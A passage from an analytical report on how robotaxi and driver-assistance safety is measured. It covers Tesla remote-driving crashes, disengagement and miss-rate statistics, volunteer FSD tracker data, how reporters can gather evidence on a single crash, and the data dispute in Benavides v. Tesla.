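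| August 2026, Austin | The operator was moving the car between a utility pole and a dumpster in an alley, and hit the dumpster | 1 mph |

Neither August crash caused any reported injury, and both cars were empty. All five speeds were within Tesla's 10 mph limit for remote driving, and the limit probably made the crashes less serious.

Transmission delay could explain some of these crashes better than others. In 300 milliseconds, a car travelling at 9 mph covers 1.2 metres, enough to hit a barricade the operator expected to miss, but at 0.4 mph it covers only about 5 centimetres. In Dallas, the operator seems more likely to have misjudged a narrow gap on a screen, although Tesla has not published its connection delays.

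Engadget reports that a safety monitor was aboard in the first two crashes. Before the July 2025 crash, the monitor had asked for help because the car would not move. If the monitor then had the time and means to stop the remote driver, that crash involved a missed intervention as well as a harmful one.

Electrek points out that a Tesla employee was driving in the Houston crash, but that the entry would read like a minor scrape by the ADS without the narratives Tesla used to withhold. Reports on the two August crashes also list the driver type as "Remote (Commercial / Test)".

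#### What five crashes cannot show

The five reported crashes during remote driving don't show how often remote drivers took over. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a post on a personal blog, blurs this distinction with the phrase "Teleoperators intervening 5 times" in its subtitle. The figure leaves out every session that ended without a reportable crash, and Tesla doesn't publish how many there were. Five crashes in 500 sessions would be alarming for a task that consists mostly of moving a car a short distance at walking pace, but five in 50,000 might be quite acceptable.

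Miles driven can't replace the missing number. Tesla reported more than 3.11 million driverless miles between January and mid-October 2026, according to AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed*. The ADS presumably drove almost all of those miles. The total excludes trips with a safety monitor aboard, so at least two of the five crashes happened on trips it doesn't include.

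Remote drivers were involved in five of the 36 robotaxi crashes Tesla had reported at the time of Electrek's count, or about 14%. That share doesn't measure how often remote sessions go wrong. It also doesn't show that people drive Tesla's cars worse than the ADS does, because remote drivers take over cars that are already stuck, often in tight spaces, and the reports include crashes that other road users caused. UA.News' *Tesla Cybercab involved in eight crashes in the US in two months* relays that there were 43 reports by November, with a median speed before the crash of 1 mph, so low speeds are not limited to the remote-driving crashes.

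The absence of such crashes at Waymo doesn't show that its method is safer overall. Waymo's staff can't drive a vehicle remotely, so if their advice doesn't free it, it has to wait for someone to come and move it. A fair comparison would weigh the scraped SUVs and dented fences from remote driving against the time that stuck vehicles spend blocking streets, but neither company has published enough data to do this.

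### How often remote drivers need correcting

*Learning from Disengagements* reports both how many mistakes remote drivers made and how far they drove, which Tesla's data does not. The study, by one researcher from the remote-driving company Vay and one from the Technical University of Darmstadt, covers 25 trainees in Las Vegas between August 2023 and December 2024. The trainees sat at a station with three screens, a steering wheel and pedals, and drove real cars on public roads with limits of up to 35 mph, in daylight and without rain. They said aloud what they were about to do. A safety driver in the car took over if they did something else, broke a traffic rule or created a possible danger.

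The study attributes 183 corrections by safety drivers over 14,292 km, or one every 78 km, to mistakes by the remote driver. It left out takeovers caused by technical failures or other people's driving.

| Reason for the correction | Share of the 183 |
|---|---|
| Did not respond in time to other road users or obstacles | 38% |
| Began to leave the lane | 22% |
| Braked too late for a sign or signal | 19% |
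| Did not stop in time for a light that was turning red | 8% |
| Other | 13% |

In 93% of the late-braking cases among the least experienced remote drivers, the driver had noticed the sign or light and called it out but didn't brake adequately. A remote driver can't feel the car slow down and has to judge distance from a screen, so they can misjudge the braking even when they know they need to brake.

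Low speed didn't prevent mistakes either. About 61% of the failures to respond to other road users happened below 6 mph, many of them at junctions, and 44% of the lane departures also happened below 6 mph. This suggests that a 10 mph limit like Tesla's would still allow many mistakes. It doesn't show that slow driving is riskier, because the trainees averaged only 13 mph and so spent a lot of time driving slowly.

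Corrections became much rarer with practice, mostly within the first 400 km. Drivers with less than 200 km of experience needed correcting for the most common form of late braking once every 165 km, compared with once every 1,270 km for those with more. Some of this improvement may not reflect learning, because only 16 of the 25 drivers contributed data beyond 500 km. The average would also improve if weaker drivers stopped contributing data earlier.

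An operator who takes over only when a car is stuck would gain this kind of experience very slowly. At a hypothetical 50 metres per session, reaching 400 km would take 8,000 sessions. Tesla told Senator Markey in a letter that its operators receive classroom and behind-the-wheel training and practise on simulated cases. This should help, but the company doesn't say how far they drive remotely before they start work. Vay's trainees had also finished a training programme before the study, and they still made these mistakes.

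According to the study, nobody established whether the mistakes would have led to danger. Some of the corrections may have been unnecessary, so one correction every 78 km is not a crash rate. But the mistakes show why it matters that a driverless robotaxi has nobody aboard to correct its remote driver.

### What Waymo and Tesla told Senator Markey

In February 2026, Senator Markey asked the companies 14 questions about their remote staff. Waymo replied on 17 February and Tesla on 26 March.

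| | Waymo | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| Who can request help | The ADS | The ADS or a rider |
| Advice about the route | Agents may suggest a path, which the ADS can refuse | Operators may give advice and change the vehicle's path |
| Direct commands | A 2 mph nudge off a fast road, unused outside training | Short moves forwards or backwards, system reboots, new waypoints |
| Remote driving | Never used | A last resort, starting from a standstill |
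| Staff | About 70 on duty, half of them in the Philippines | Centres in Austin and Palo Alto, with no numbers given |
| Transmission delay | Median figures | Not given |
| How often remote staff help | Withheld | Withheld |
| Incidents in which remote staff played a part | Withheld | Withheld |
| Internal policies | Withheld | Withheld |

Both companies say that they log what remote staff do and audit a sample of it, so they should be able to answer the question about frequency, but they cite trade secrets instead. Waymo also argues that the number of requests is "not material" to understanding how well its ADS performs, because the ADS resolves most of them itself. Waymo has a point, since a raw count of requests would have the same weakness as a count of disengagements, but that is a reason to publish more detail rather than nothing. Separate figures for requests sent, requests that the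 ADS resolved alone, answers that changed what the vehicle did and answers that proved wrong would be far more informative, and wouldn't reveal how the software works.

Waymo's refusal to describe incidents is harder to defend. Senator Markey had asked for every crash, disengagement or near miss that remote assistance had contributed to. Waymo declined five weeks after its agent gave the wrong answer in Austin, and the public learned of that answer from the NTSB on 3 March. In its letter, Waymo says it doesn't ask NHTSA to withhold the narratives in its crash reports. That is better than Tesla's past practice, but there was no crash in Austin, so no crash report would have mentioned the agent.

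On 31 March, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) announced that he had urged NHTSA to investigate the industry's remote operations. He also said he was preparing legislation on where remote staff may work, what qualifications they need, how much delay is acceptable and what companies must report.

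## What a fleet's interventions say about its safety

A company that has classified its drivers' interventions and searched its recordings for missed ones can estimate how often its vehicles would have caused harm if nobody had been monitoring them. It needs four counts, all covering the same number of miles, M.

| Count | Meaning |
|---|---|
| A | Interventions that were needed and made in time |
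| B | Missed interventions |
| C | Unnecessary interventions |
| H = A + B | Harms the system would have met alone |

All four depend on the choice of harm, such as collisions or traffic violations. The counts give four measures:

- miles per disengagement = M / (A + C)
- share of takeovers that were needed = A / (A + C)
- miss rate = B / (A + B)
- unassisted harm rate = H / M

Miles per disengagement is the best known of these measures, probably because it requires only a list of takeovers and the distance driven. The other three require someone to judge which takeovers were necessary, look for missed interventions, or both.

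### Two invented fleets

Suppose two fleets each drive 100,000 miles with safety drivers aboard.

| | First fleet | Second fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Takeovers (A + C) | 40 | 8 |
| Needed and made in time (A) | 2 | 6 |
| Unnecessary (C) | 38 | 2 |
| Missed (B) | 0 | 3 |
| Miles per disengagement | 2,500 | 12,500 |
| Share of takeovers that were needed | 5% | 75% |
| Miss rate | 0% | 33% |
| Harms the system would have met alone (H) | 2 | 9 |

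The second fleet drives five times as many miles per disengagement as the first, but without safety drivers it would have had nine harms, compared with two for the first. The first fleet has a fairly good system and cautious drivers, while the second has a worse system and drivers who step in less readily.

A formula connects the measures:

H / M = disengagements per mile × share needed ÷ (1 − miss rate)

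For the second fleet, that is 8 × 0.75 ÷ 0.67, or 9 harms per 100,000 miles. A fall in the disengagement rate therefore shows that a system has become safer only if the share of interventions that were needed and the miss rate have stayed about the same.

The values of H also hold only if the engineers separated A from C correctly and found every miss. If they found only one of the second fleet's three misses, H would appear to be 7. If they never looked for misses, it would appear to be 6, and the drivers would seem to have missed nothing. The example also assumes that no harm came too suddenly for a driver to prevent, because A + B leaves out such harms even though they would happen with or without a driver. Finally, it assumes that the drivers who missed an intervention never touched the controls, because late takeovers would add to the disengagements.

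### How much a few events can show

The second fleet had nine harms, but its next 100,000 miles could bring more or fewer. If harms happen independently and at a constant rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, in which the chance of exactly k events is e^(−λ) λ^k / k!, where λ is the long-run average. A 95% interval gives the averages that are reasonably compatible with an observed count. For two events it runs from about 0.2 to 7.2, and for nine events from about 4.1 to 17.1.

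The intervals overlap, so an average of five or six would fit either fleet. Comparing the two counts directly is a better test. If the fleets were equally safe, each of the 11 harms would be equally likely to occur in either fleet, and a split at least as uneven as nine to two would happen about 6.5% of the time. That is fair but inconclusive evidence that the second system is worse, and it gives little indication of how much worse. With ten times the miles and the same rates, the intervals would run from 12 to 31 and from 72 to 111, which would settle whether the second system is worse.

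The miss rates are even less certain. Drivers who miss half of the interventions they should make would still have a 25% chance of making both when only two are needed, so the first fleet's perfect record is very weak evidence that its drivers are good.

Real crash counts need the same caution. Jalopnik's *Tesla's Texas Robotaxis Crash 4 Times More Often Than A Human Driver* relays a count of 14 crashes in about 800,000 miles in Austin by February 2026, or one every 57,000 miles. The 95% interval runs from one every 34,000 miles to one every 105,000. Five of the 14 crashes came in the last two of eight months. If the risk was the same every month, there was about a 26% chance of five or more in those two, so the increase is weak evidence for Jalopnik's claim that the cars were getting worse. The article's stronger point is that nobody outside Tesla knows how many crashes the monitors aboard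 prevented, which is A, and no one can calculate H without it.

A count of zero also leaves a lot of uncertainty. The chance of seeing no events when λ are expected is e^(−λ), which falls to 5% when λ is 3, so the 95% upper bound on the rate after zero events in M miles is about 3 / M. In July 2026, Tesla's AI chief told investors that the company's robotaxis had driven more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). By this rule, the true rate could still be as high as one notable incident every 127,000 miles.

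Tesla estimates that the average American driver has one major collision every 660,164 miles. A fleet with the same collision rate would have a 56% chance of driving 380,000 miles without a major collision, and a fleet with five times that rate would have a 6% chance. The word "notable" could also exclude minor crashes.

Road testing alone is an impractical way to show that very rare harms are as rare as claimed. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) mention one death per 10 billion miles as a rate that successful self-driving vehicles might reach, in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. By the rule above, demonstrating that rate would take 30 billion miles without a death. They propose combining road tests with evidence gathered beforehand, such as checks on a simple subsystem that brings the vehicle to a safe stop.

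Suppose, with invented numbers, that engineers want to be 95% confident that harm is rarer than one per 100,000 miles. From road tests alone, they need about 300,000 miles without harm. Now suppose that earlier evidence already justifies 80% confidence that the rate is one per million miles or better. Zhao and colleagues make the most pessimistic assumptions compatible with that belief, which after n miles without harm give

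confidence = 0.8 e^(−n/1,000,000) ÷ (0.8 e^(−n/1,000,000) + 0.2 e^(−n/100,000))

This reaches 95% after about 173,000 miles. The comparison is rough, because the first confidence is about how often a bad system would pass the test, while the second is about how likely this system is to be good. The saving also holds only if the engineers can justify the 80%.

### When the safety driver leaves

With a safety driver aboard, the harms are those the driver fails to prevent, B, plus any that the takeovers themselves cause. Without the driver, the harms that necessary interventions had prevented, A, also happen, so the total becomes A + B. Harms per 100,000 miles rise from zero to two in the first invented fleet and from three to nine in the second. The unnecessary takeovers disappear, along with any crashes they would have caused.

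Remote assistants may be able to handle some of the takeovers counted in A. Suppose blocked roads count as harms, and four of the second fleet's six needed takeovers freed a stuck vehicle while the other two prevented collisions. If remote assistants could free the vehicle in time in three of those four cases, the total would be six harms instead of nine. They would be too slow to prevent the two collisions, and a wrong answer from them could cause a new harm.

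This calculation assumes that streets, traffic, weather and software stay the same. But a company may begin driverless service on easier streets, which would lower the number of harms, or expand to a city its software handles less well, which would raise it.

Supervised collision rates can't be used in place of H either. According to *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* (2026), Tesla counted one major collision every 6,006,200 miles over 12 months of driving with FSD (Supervised), the driver assistance software it sells to owners. Teslas that people drove manually with active safety features had one every 2,031,221 miles. Nobody has audited these figures independently. Even if they are right, the FSD (Supervised) figure includes only collisions that the supervising driver did not prevent.

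Tesla's *Article 39*, a dashboard of evidence for European regulators, likewise attributes the low collision rates partly to the driver's ability to take over and to the system that monitors the driver's attention. It also acknowledges that the comparisons across Tesla's fleet don't control for congestion, weather, time of day or the complexity of the situation, any of which could affect when people switch the software on.

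Supervised and unsupervised miles should therefore stay separate. In December 2026, Tesla announced that its robotaxis had covered 10 million autonomous miles. Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that it was unclear whether the total included supervised operations. If it did, dividing the fleet's crashes by those miles would mix B for some of the miles with H for the rest.

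### Why comparisons between companies and years fail

Before it abandoned disengagement reports, the California DMV said they were "not designed for comparative analysis across companies". The formula for H shows that ranking companies by disengagement rate assumes they all have the same share of needed takeovers and the same miss rate.

*Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) makes a similar assumption for a single company. It equates a figure of one disengagement per 60,000 miles for Waymo with one potential accident every 750,000 to 3 million miles, which treats 2% to 8% of disengagements as accidents avoided. The same conversion gives 0.8 to 3.2 harms for the first invented fleet, which fits the true figure of two, but at most 0.6 for the second, where the true figure is nine.

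#### Roads and miles

Starsky Robotics, a self-driving truck company, pointed out on HackerNoon that the route from Houston to Phoenix is more than 1,100 miles of mostly highway driving, which is surely easier than driving the same distance inside New York City. A company could also switch its system on only where it performs best and truthfully report very long runs without a disengagement.

The mix of roads changes from year to year even within one fleet. Motorhead reports that the share of FSD miles driven off the highway rose from 36% in Tesla's November 2025 report to 42% in its October 2026 report. Suppose the software needed a takeover every 1,000 miles off the highway and every 5,000 miles on it. The shift in roads alone would lower the overall figure from about 2,050 miles per takeover to 1,870.

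California's figures also excluded miles driven under deployment permits, so a company that moved its most reliable vehicles into commercial service stopped reporting on them. Its remaining test miles could then look worse even as its vehicles improved.

#### Drivers and definitions

Instructions to drivers set their threshold for taking over, and unofficial pressure can also change it. Starsky once displayed miles per disengagement prominently on a status board, and its managers made clear that investors cared about the number. The number improved for several weeks, until the chief technology officer rode in the truck and found that it still had problems. The safety driver had stopped disengaging as long as the truck didn't endanger other traffic, because he thought this helped the company. If drifting out of a lane counts as a harm, some takeovers had moved from A to B, which improved the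 published measure.

Differences in what companies record can also affect disengagement rates more than anything else does. Khan, LeMaster and Najm (2024), in *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)*, review an earlier analysis of 159,840 Californian disengagements over about 3.7 million miles, or one every 23 miles. Two companies had filed about 147,000 of them, so the statewide average was a poor guide to most of the companies in it. The earlier researchers set those two companies' reports aside because they labelled every takeover that a person started "operator takeover". In the 2022 and 2023 reports, Khan and colleagues found distinct descriptions in only 4% of cases, so an outsider would usually have had too little information to apply one definition to every company.

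*Autonomous Vehicle Benchmarking using Unbiased Metrics* (2020) recommends adjusting disengagement counts for time and distance, since five disengagements in 10 miles mean something different from five in 10,000. California's reports already gave the miles, so for them this adjustment solves only the easiest part of the problem. The paper also adjusts its measures for how dependable the safety driver is, which is closer to what the formula requires. But a company can't know how dependable its drivers are without looking for the interventions they missed.

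### Volunteer data on Tesla's driving software

The FSD Community Tracker collects reports from Tesla owners who use FSD (Supervised), which is driver assistance, so the disengagements they report are not those of an ADS. The tracker's best-known figure is miles per critical disengagement, where "critical" means that the driver took over for safety, for example to avoid an accident, running a red light or driving on the wrong side of the road. Taking over because the car is in the wrong lane, or out of courtesy, is non-critical. A tap on the accelerator counts as an intervention but not as a disengagement.

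The owners log these events during the drive and decide themselves which are critical. Someone who brakes for a stopped car will probably call the takeover critical, even if the software would have stopped too, so the count includes some unnecessary takeovers. It also leaves out misses, as any list of takeovers does. The figure is therefore roughly M divided by the sum of A and an unknown part of C.

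In July 2025, Fortune (2025) reported about 340 miles per critical disengagement for version 13.2.9 of Tesla's software. Elon Musk had cited the tracker as proof of progress while refusing to share Tesla's own data. The newest figures come from Roth's personal blog post *The Tracker Shows a Collapse*, which gives about 1,950 miles for version 14 as of June 2026, compared with 395 for version 13.2.9. That would be nearly a fivefold improvement. The figure for version 13.2.9 is higher than Fortune's presumably because more data had come in.

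#### Who reports, and how much

The data behind these figures is limited. Roth found records for 387 volunteers, who tend to be experienced and motivated, and the tracker gives top contributors weekly recognition. The volunteers may notice more problems than ordinary owners, or they may drive on roads where they already know the software works.

Early figures for a new version can come from very few drives. Version 14.1 appeared to reach 9,300 city miles per critical disengagement and then "collapse" when Tesla released the next version widely. Roth attributes most of this to the small number of early drives. If the 9,300 figure had come from two critical disengagements in 18,600 miles, the 95% interval would run from about 2,600 to 77,000 miles per disengagement, and chance alone could explain a fall to about 2,600.

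Roth also argues that newcomers didn't cause the fall, because leaving out people with under 50 miles changed the share of drives without a critical disengagement by at most half a percentage point. That argument is weak, because half a point could halve the headline figure of miles per critical disengagement. If drives average 10 miles, 99.5% of drives without a critical disengagement means about one critical disengagement every 2,000 miles, and 99% means about one every 1,000.

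Comparing the same people before and after an update avoids some of these problems. Roth did this for versions 13 and 14, and the share of drives without a critical disengagement rose by an average of 1.6 percentage points. But only 17 people had usable data for both versions. All of them had logged at least one critical disengagement on each version, so the comparison left out anyone whose car stopped having them.

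An earlier article in Fortune (2025) shows how much the choice of roads and versions affects the figures. In January 2025, the tracker's figure for city driving alone was 40 miles per critical intervention, up from 21. The highway figures seemed to leap when the older group of versions included some from before Tesla rebuilt its highway software. The improvement looked much steadier when the comparison began after that change.

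#### Streaks and a 25-fold claim

Tesla also gives owners a reason not to take over. Its cars count "streaks" of miles without a manual disengagement, and InsideEVs' *Critics Slam Tesla's Gamification Of FSD As Driver Hits 25,000-Mile Streak* describes an owner who reached 25,000 miles. In one of his videos, the car drives past a do-not-enter sign to park. If a traffic violation counts as harm, this was a missed intervention, and the streak continued. Other owners have unbuckled their seat belts while moving to make the car pull over, because that doesn't end a streak. If people who report to the tracker do the same, its figures will improve even if the software doesn't.

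In November 2026, Tesla claimed that version 15 had improved the "critical intervention rate" by 25 times. Neither *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* nor Nedelea's *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto* identifies a baseline for the claim, and Tesla hasn't defined a critical intervention. The first customers were only just receiving the software, so the figure presumably comes from Tesla's own testing. Nobody outside Tesla knows whether the company counts the same events as the volunteers, so multiplying the tracker's 1,950 miles by 25, which gives about 49,000, may not be valid.

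Roth makes this kind of comparison when he projects that FSD will reach Waymo's level around 2031. He compares the volunteers' critical disengagements with the roughly 30,000 city miles between disengagements that he gives for Waymo before it removed its safety drivers. The two figures use different definitions and come from different drivers and roads, and the trend line is based on six data points.

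He also divides Tesla's earlier figure of 5.3 million miles per major crash by 1,950, and gets about 2,700 critical disengagements per crash. This ratio can't show how often the software would crash alone, because drivers were supervising when the crashes happened. It also doesn't show that drivers missed only one needed intervention in 2,700, because many critical disengagements prevent something much less serious than a major crash, such as running a red light on an empty street.

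### The best case for the disengagement rate

Disengagements are far more common than harms, so a company can detect a change in them much sooner. Suppose it drives the same 10,000 miles of test routes before and after an update, and disengagements fall from 50 to 30. Chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 3% of the time. If needed interventions fell from two to one over the same miles, the company couldn't tell whether the drop was due to chance.

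*Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (2021) uses this advantage. It records the day of each Californian disengagement from December 2017 to November 2019 and spreads each vehicle's monthly mileage evenly over the days to follow the rate over time. Waymo and Cruise had about 0.1 disengagements per 1,000 miles over more than a million miles, or at least 100 events. The 95% interval for 100 events is about 81 to 122, which is proportionally much narrower than the intervals for two or nine events. *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR* (2025) includes the same data in a public collection and treats the disengagement rate as representing the reliability of the vehicles' AI.

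Zhao and colleagues fitted software reliability models to 51 months of Waymo's disengagements. They found that the models could predict future disengagements well enough to help plan road tests, but warned against using such predictions to judge safety.

One of their reasons is that the miss rate may rise as the software improves and drivers grow complacent. Suppose the first invented fleet's takeovers fall from 40 to 20 over the same distance, and 5% of them are still needed. If the miss rate has risen from zero to 50%, H is 20 × 0.05 ÷ 0.5, which is still two. The system is no safer, even though its miles per disengagement have doubled. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) also warns that the rate may change if engineers adjust the threshold at which the vehicle disengages itself.

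It helps to track disengagements by people separately from those by the system. *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) reviews research in which system-initiated disengagements fell with experience while those by drivers stayed common. The researchers took this as a sign that people still didn't trust the vehicles, but companies may also have started driving on harder streets. Another study in the review found the reports too repetitive and lacking in detail to reconstruct many of the events, so it is hard to tell from them which explanation is right.

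Zhao and colleagues also point out that a good trend doesn't guarantee that the latest update is an improvement. A model that extrapolates from past versions won't detect a bad update until the failures begin. The volunteer data may contain a small example. Roth found that a smaller share of drives had no disengagements in version 14.3.2, even among experienced users, and that the share recovered in 14.3.3. The share without a critical disengagement hardly changed, so the update may have mostly made drives less comfortable, but the average for version 14 alone wouldn't have shown the drop.

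Fixed routes make it easier to compare versions. Tesla reports no safety-critical events in more than 230,000 tests on set routes in six European cities. Each test covers one encounter with something like a roundabout or crosswalk. By the rule for zero events, the true rate could still be as high as one in about 77,000 encounters. If a car has five such encounters a mile, that is about one event every 15,000 miles. Repeated passes through the same roundabout provide less information than the same number of passes through different ones.

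Starsky concluded that it might still use miles per disengagement internally to compare versions on similar runs, while examining each disengagement individually. The comparison would be stronger if the company also kept its instructions and definitions fixed and had the same reviewers check samples of both takeovers and uninterrupted driving for each version. Where it is safe, drivers should not know which version they are monitoring, because a driver who expects the new version to be better may wait longer before taking over.

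## What evidence to seek in a single case, and how to weigh it

Fleet-wide figures can't settle a single case. Even if only 5% of a company's takeovers are necessary, the one a reporter is asking about may have saved a life. Judging that takeover requires evidence from the incident, and the company usually holds most of it.

### Six questions, in order

The order matters because each answer affects the next question. For example, if a person was already driving, there is little point in asking whether the ADS would have braked.

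#### What was engaged, and when?

The best evidence is the control log, the vehicle's time-stamped record of what was steering, braking and accelerating. It can show when automated mode ended, often to a fraction of a second, but it can show why only if the software also recorded a reason.

Reporters should ask about steering, speed control and emergency braking separately, because they can switch off at different times. Federal crash reports are less precise. Under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), a system counts as "engaged" if someone tried to switch it on in the 30 seconds before the crash, even if the system rejected the attempt. Companies have also sometimes reported Level 2 driver assistance as an ADS, and the reverse, according to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the web page that accompanies the data.

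#### Who acted first?

The log should also show when someone first pressed a pedal or turned the wheel. If that came before automated mode ended, the person probably started the takeover. Cabin video can show a foot or hand moving earlier.

If remote staff were involved, their session record should show who started the session, what request the vehicle sent and how the staff answered. This record may be the only evidence of their advice. It should also show when each message was sent and received, so that investigators can tell whether a delay came from the decision or the connection.

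Timestamps from different sources often don't match. The clock on a shop's security camera may be several seconds off, which is longer than most takeovers last. The simplest solution is to find an event that appears in every record, such as the impact, and count backwards from it.

#### What had the vehicle detected and planned?

The best evidence is the list of objects the ADS had detected and the path it had planned when the person took over. These records can show, for example, that the ADS had detected a pedestrian but predicted that she would wait at the kerb. Exterior video cannot replace these records, because the ADS may not have detected a pedestrian who is obvious on video.

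An ADS keeps revising its plan, so the planned path doesn't prove what it would have done. A plan that already included enough braking is fairly good evidence that the takeover was unnecessary, but a plan without braking is weaker evidence that it was necessary.

#### What could the person see?

Cabin video shows where the person was looking, and exterior video shows roughly what was there. A visit to the site at the same time of day and in similar weather also helps, because cameras can make a street look much darker than it was, as happened with the Tempe crash video.

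Witnesses can describe things a camera didn't record, such as a horn or a pedestrian waving the vehicle on. They are much less reliable on speed, and people on the pavement usually can't tell whether a person or the software was braking.

The company's instructions show how readily it wanted operators to take over, and shift records show how long the operator involved had been working. Both can help explain why the operator acted or failed to act, but neither shows whether the vehicle needed help.

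#### How much time remained?

Speed and distance are enough to judge roughly whether an intervention was needed, by working out how much time there was to react and brake. The control log is the best source for both. Many ordinary cars also have an event data recorder, which stores speed, braking and similar data around a crash. In the United States, that data belongs to the vehicle's owner. A robotaxi company therefore controls the recorder data from its own cars, but the owner of the other car in a crash can have a specialist download the data from theirs.

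Most current recorders keep only about five seconds of data from before a crash, so they may not cover the whole takeover. *NHTSA Vehicle Recorder Rule Highlights Crash Data Protocols* (Haling, 2026) reports that a longer recording requirement will phase in from September 2028 and cover all new recorder-equipped vehicles from most manufacturers by September 2031.

#### What would have followed without the intervention?

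The best evidence is usually a simulation, reported with the software version used, the assumptions made and an account of which harms it counted. A statement such as "Our simulation showed no collision" omits all of these details.

If nobody intervened, the three tests for a missed intervention apply instead.

### Where an outsider can get the evidence

The delays in this table are rough, and those for local records vary a great deal between states and agencies.

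| Source | Usual delay | What is usually missing |
|---|---|---|
| Federal crash data under the SGO | One to three months | The day of the crash, part of the vehicle's identification number, and sometimes the narrative |
| Police and state crash reports | Days to weeks, or longer if there is a criminal investigation | Names and contact details, and often any reliable account of the automation |
| Emergency calls and dispatch records | Days to weeks after a request | Callers' details and medical information |
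| NHTSA investigation and recall files | Days for the opening summary, months for the company's answers | Confidential business information |
| NTSB reports and dockets | Weeks for a preliminary report, one to two years for the rest | Most crashes, because the NTSB investigates very few |
| Court filings | Months to years | Sealed exhibits, and evidence from cases that settle early |

Recordings of emergency calls are the first evidence to seek, because some agencies erase them after a few months. People on these calls often speak frankly, before anyone has asked them to justify what they did. Police body cameras can capture similar statements.

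NHTSA publishes federal crash data every month. A company that learns of a minor ADS crash must report it by the 15th of the following month, so a crash in early March may not appear until May. The public file gives only the month and year, so a reporter has to match the crash by its location, the vehicle involved and what the vehicle hit. Each report has a number and a version, and earlier versions may show what the company has changed.

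A company that reports a crash hasn't necessarily verified the facts. NHTSA warns that first reports may be incomplete. Companies must update them when they receive new information, but they don't have to look for it. They do have a legal reason to be accurate, because an incomplete or untruthful report, unlike a press statement, can lead to civil penalties of up to $27,874 a day.

A reporter's questions may even lead to a crash report to NHTSA. Under the agency's order, a company has notice of a crash when it receives information about it from any source, including the media, whether or not it has verified the facts. If the crash meets the other conditions, the reporting deadline then starts.

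A redaction may also be temporary. The agency's lawyers can reject a company's claim that a narrative is confidential, and Tesla's robotaxi narratives became public in May 2026 after months of redaction. Later releases are worth checking for the same report number.

NHTSA's investigation files can help a reporter find similar incidents. In early December 2026, NHTSA listed 4,194 investigations of all kinds. The letters at the start of each investigation's number show its type: PE for a preliminary evaluation, EA for a more detailed engineering analysis, RQ for a check on an earlier recall and DP for a petition asking for an investigation. The opening summaries on Avride and Waymo list the numbers of the crash reports they are based on, so anyone can look up those reports. Summaries can have gaps, though, and one on Ford's rear-view cameras mentions only "a redacted number of related failures".

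Incidents without a crash don't appear in the federal crash data, but investigators can still learn of them. When NHTSA opened its 2024 investigation of Waymo, 5 of the 22 incidents were not crashes. The agency found some incidents, such as vehicles driving towards oncoming traffic, through public reports.

Fire departments may also have records of vehicles that got in their way. Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026) describes a letter of 8 July in which NHTSA told developers that driverless vehicles had repeatedly driven into emergency scenes or blocked ambulances and firefighters. NHTSA has since opened a public docket on new guidance covering remote assistance and what should happen after a crash, and companies' comments there may be worth reading.

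### Disputed data in *Benavides v. Tesla*

On the evening of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S near Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a T-junction at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was seriously injured.

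A jury decided *Benavides v. Tesla* in 2025. The case concerned driver assistance, not an ADS, so McGee was the driver throughout, but it is useful here because the two sides argued over the kind of data needed to judge an intervention.

#### How the plaintiffs recovered it

After a serious crash, a Tesla compiles a "snapshot" of its video and sensor data and sends it to the company. Thadani and Siddiqui's *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* reports that in one fatal crash, Tesla's servers confirmed receiving the snapshot, and the car then marked its own copy for deletion, which is standard for Teslas. About two months later, a Florida Highway Patrol investigator took the car's computers to a Tesla service centre, where a technician gave him a drive of data but told him that it was corrupted.

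Angulo and the Benavides family began asking Tesla for the crash data in May 2023. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025), Tesla found video from the front camera and some logs, but not the snapshot. It had searched its servers using the ID numbers of the car's computer and the trip, and concluded that the car had never sent the snapshot.

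In August 2024, the plaintiffs obtained the computers from the Highway Patrol. Tesla suggested switching on the Autopilot computer to see its contents. Greentheonly, a hacker working for the plaintiffs, strongly objected because starting the computer could trigger a software update and destroy the data. The two sides eventually agreed on terms for extracting the data. Greentheonly worked from a forensic copy, an exact duplicate of the stored data, and within minutes found the snapshot data and confirmation that Tesla had received it. Tesla then acknowledged that the snapshot had been on its servers all along.

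#### What it showed

The snapshot showed that the car had detected a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away, and had planned a path straight through the Tahoe. The car did not brake for the obstacles or give McGee an audible warning, according to the *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025).

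Tesla's lawyer told the jury that the data proved McGee had time to react. The plaintiffs' lawyer said the same data showed that the car had failed to warn him that the road was ending. Both may be right. With the reaction time and braking assumed earlier, a driver at 62 mph needs about 3.5 seconds to stop. McGee accepted that, if he had been watching, he could have seen the junction clearly from at least 1,000 feet, or 11 seconds away at that speed. He had plenty of time to prevent the crash.

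But if the car had braked equally hard as soon as it detected the Tahoe at 170 feet, it would have slowed to about 15 mph before impact. A warning at that distance would have done little good, because a driver who began reacting then would still have hit the Tahoe at about 56 mph. The plaintiffs also said that the car's radar had detected the Tahoe from more than 350 feet away. A warning then would have left 3.9 seconds, just enough to stop.

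McGee had pressed the accelerator to go faster than the 45 mph that Autopilot allowed on that road. Autopilot was still steering, but Tesla and the plaintiffs disagreed about whether pressing the pedal had disabled speed control and emergency braking. Autopilot then aborted about 1.65 seconds before impact, with no cause given. A record of its status at impact would have shown it off, even though it had been steering less than two seconds earlier.

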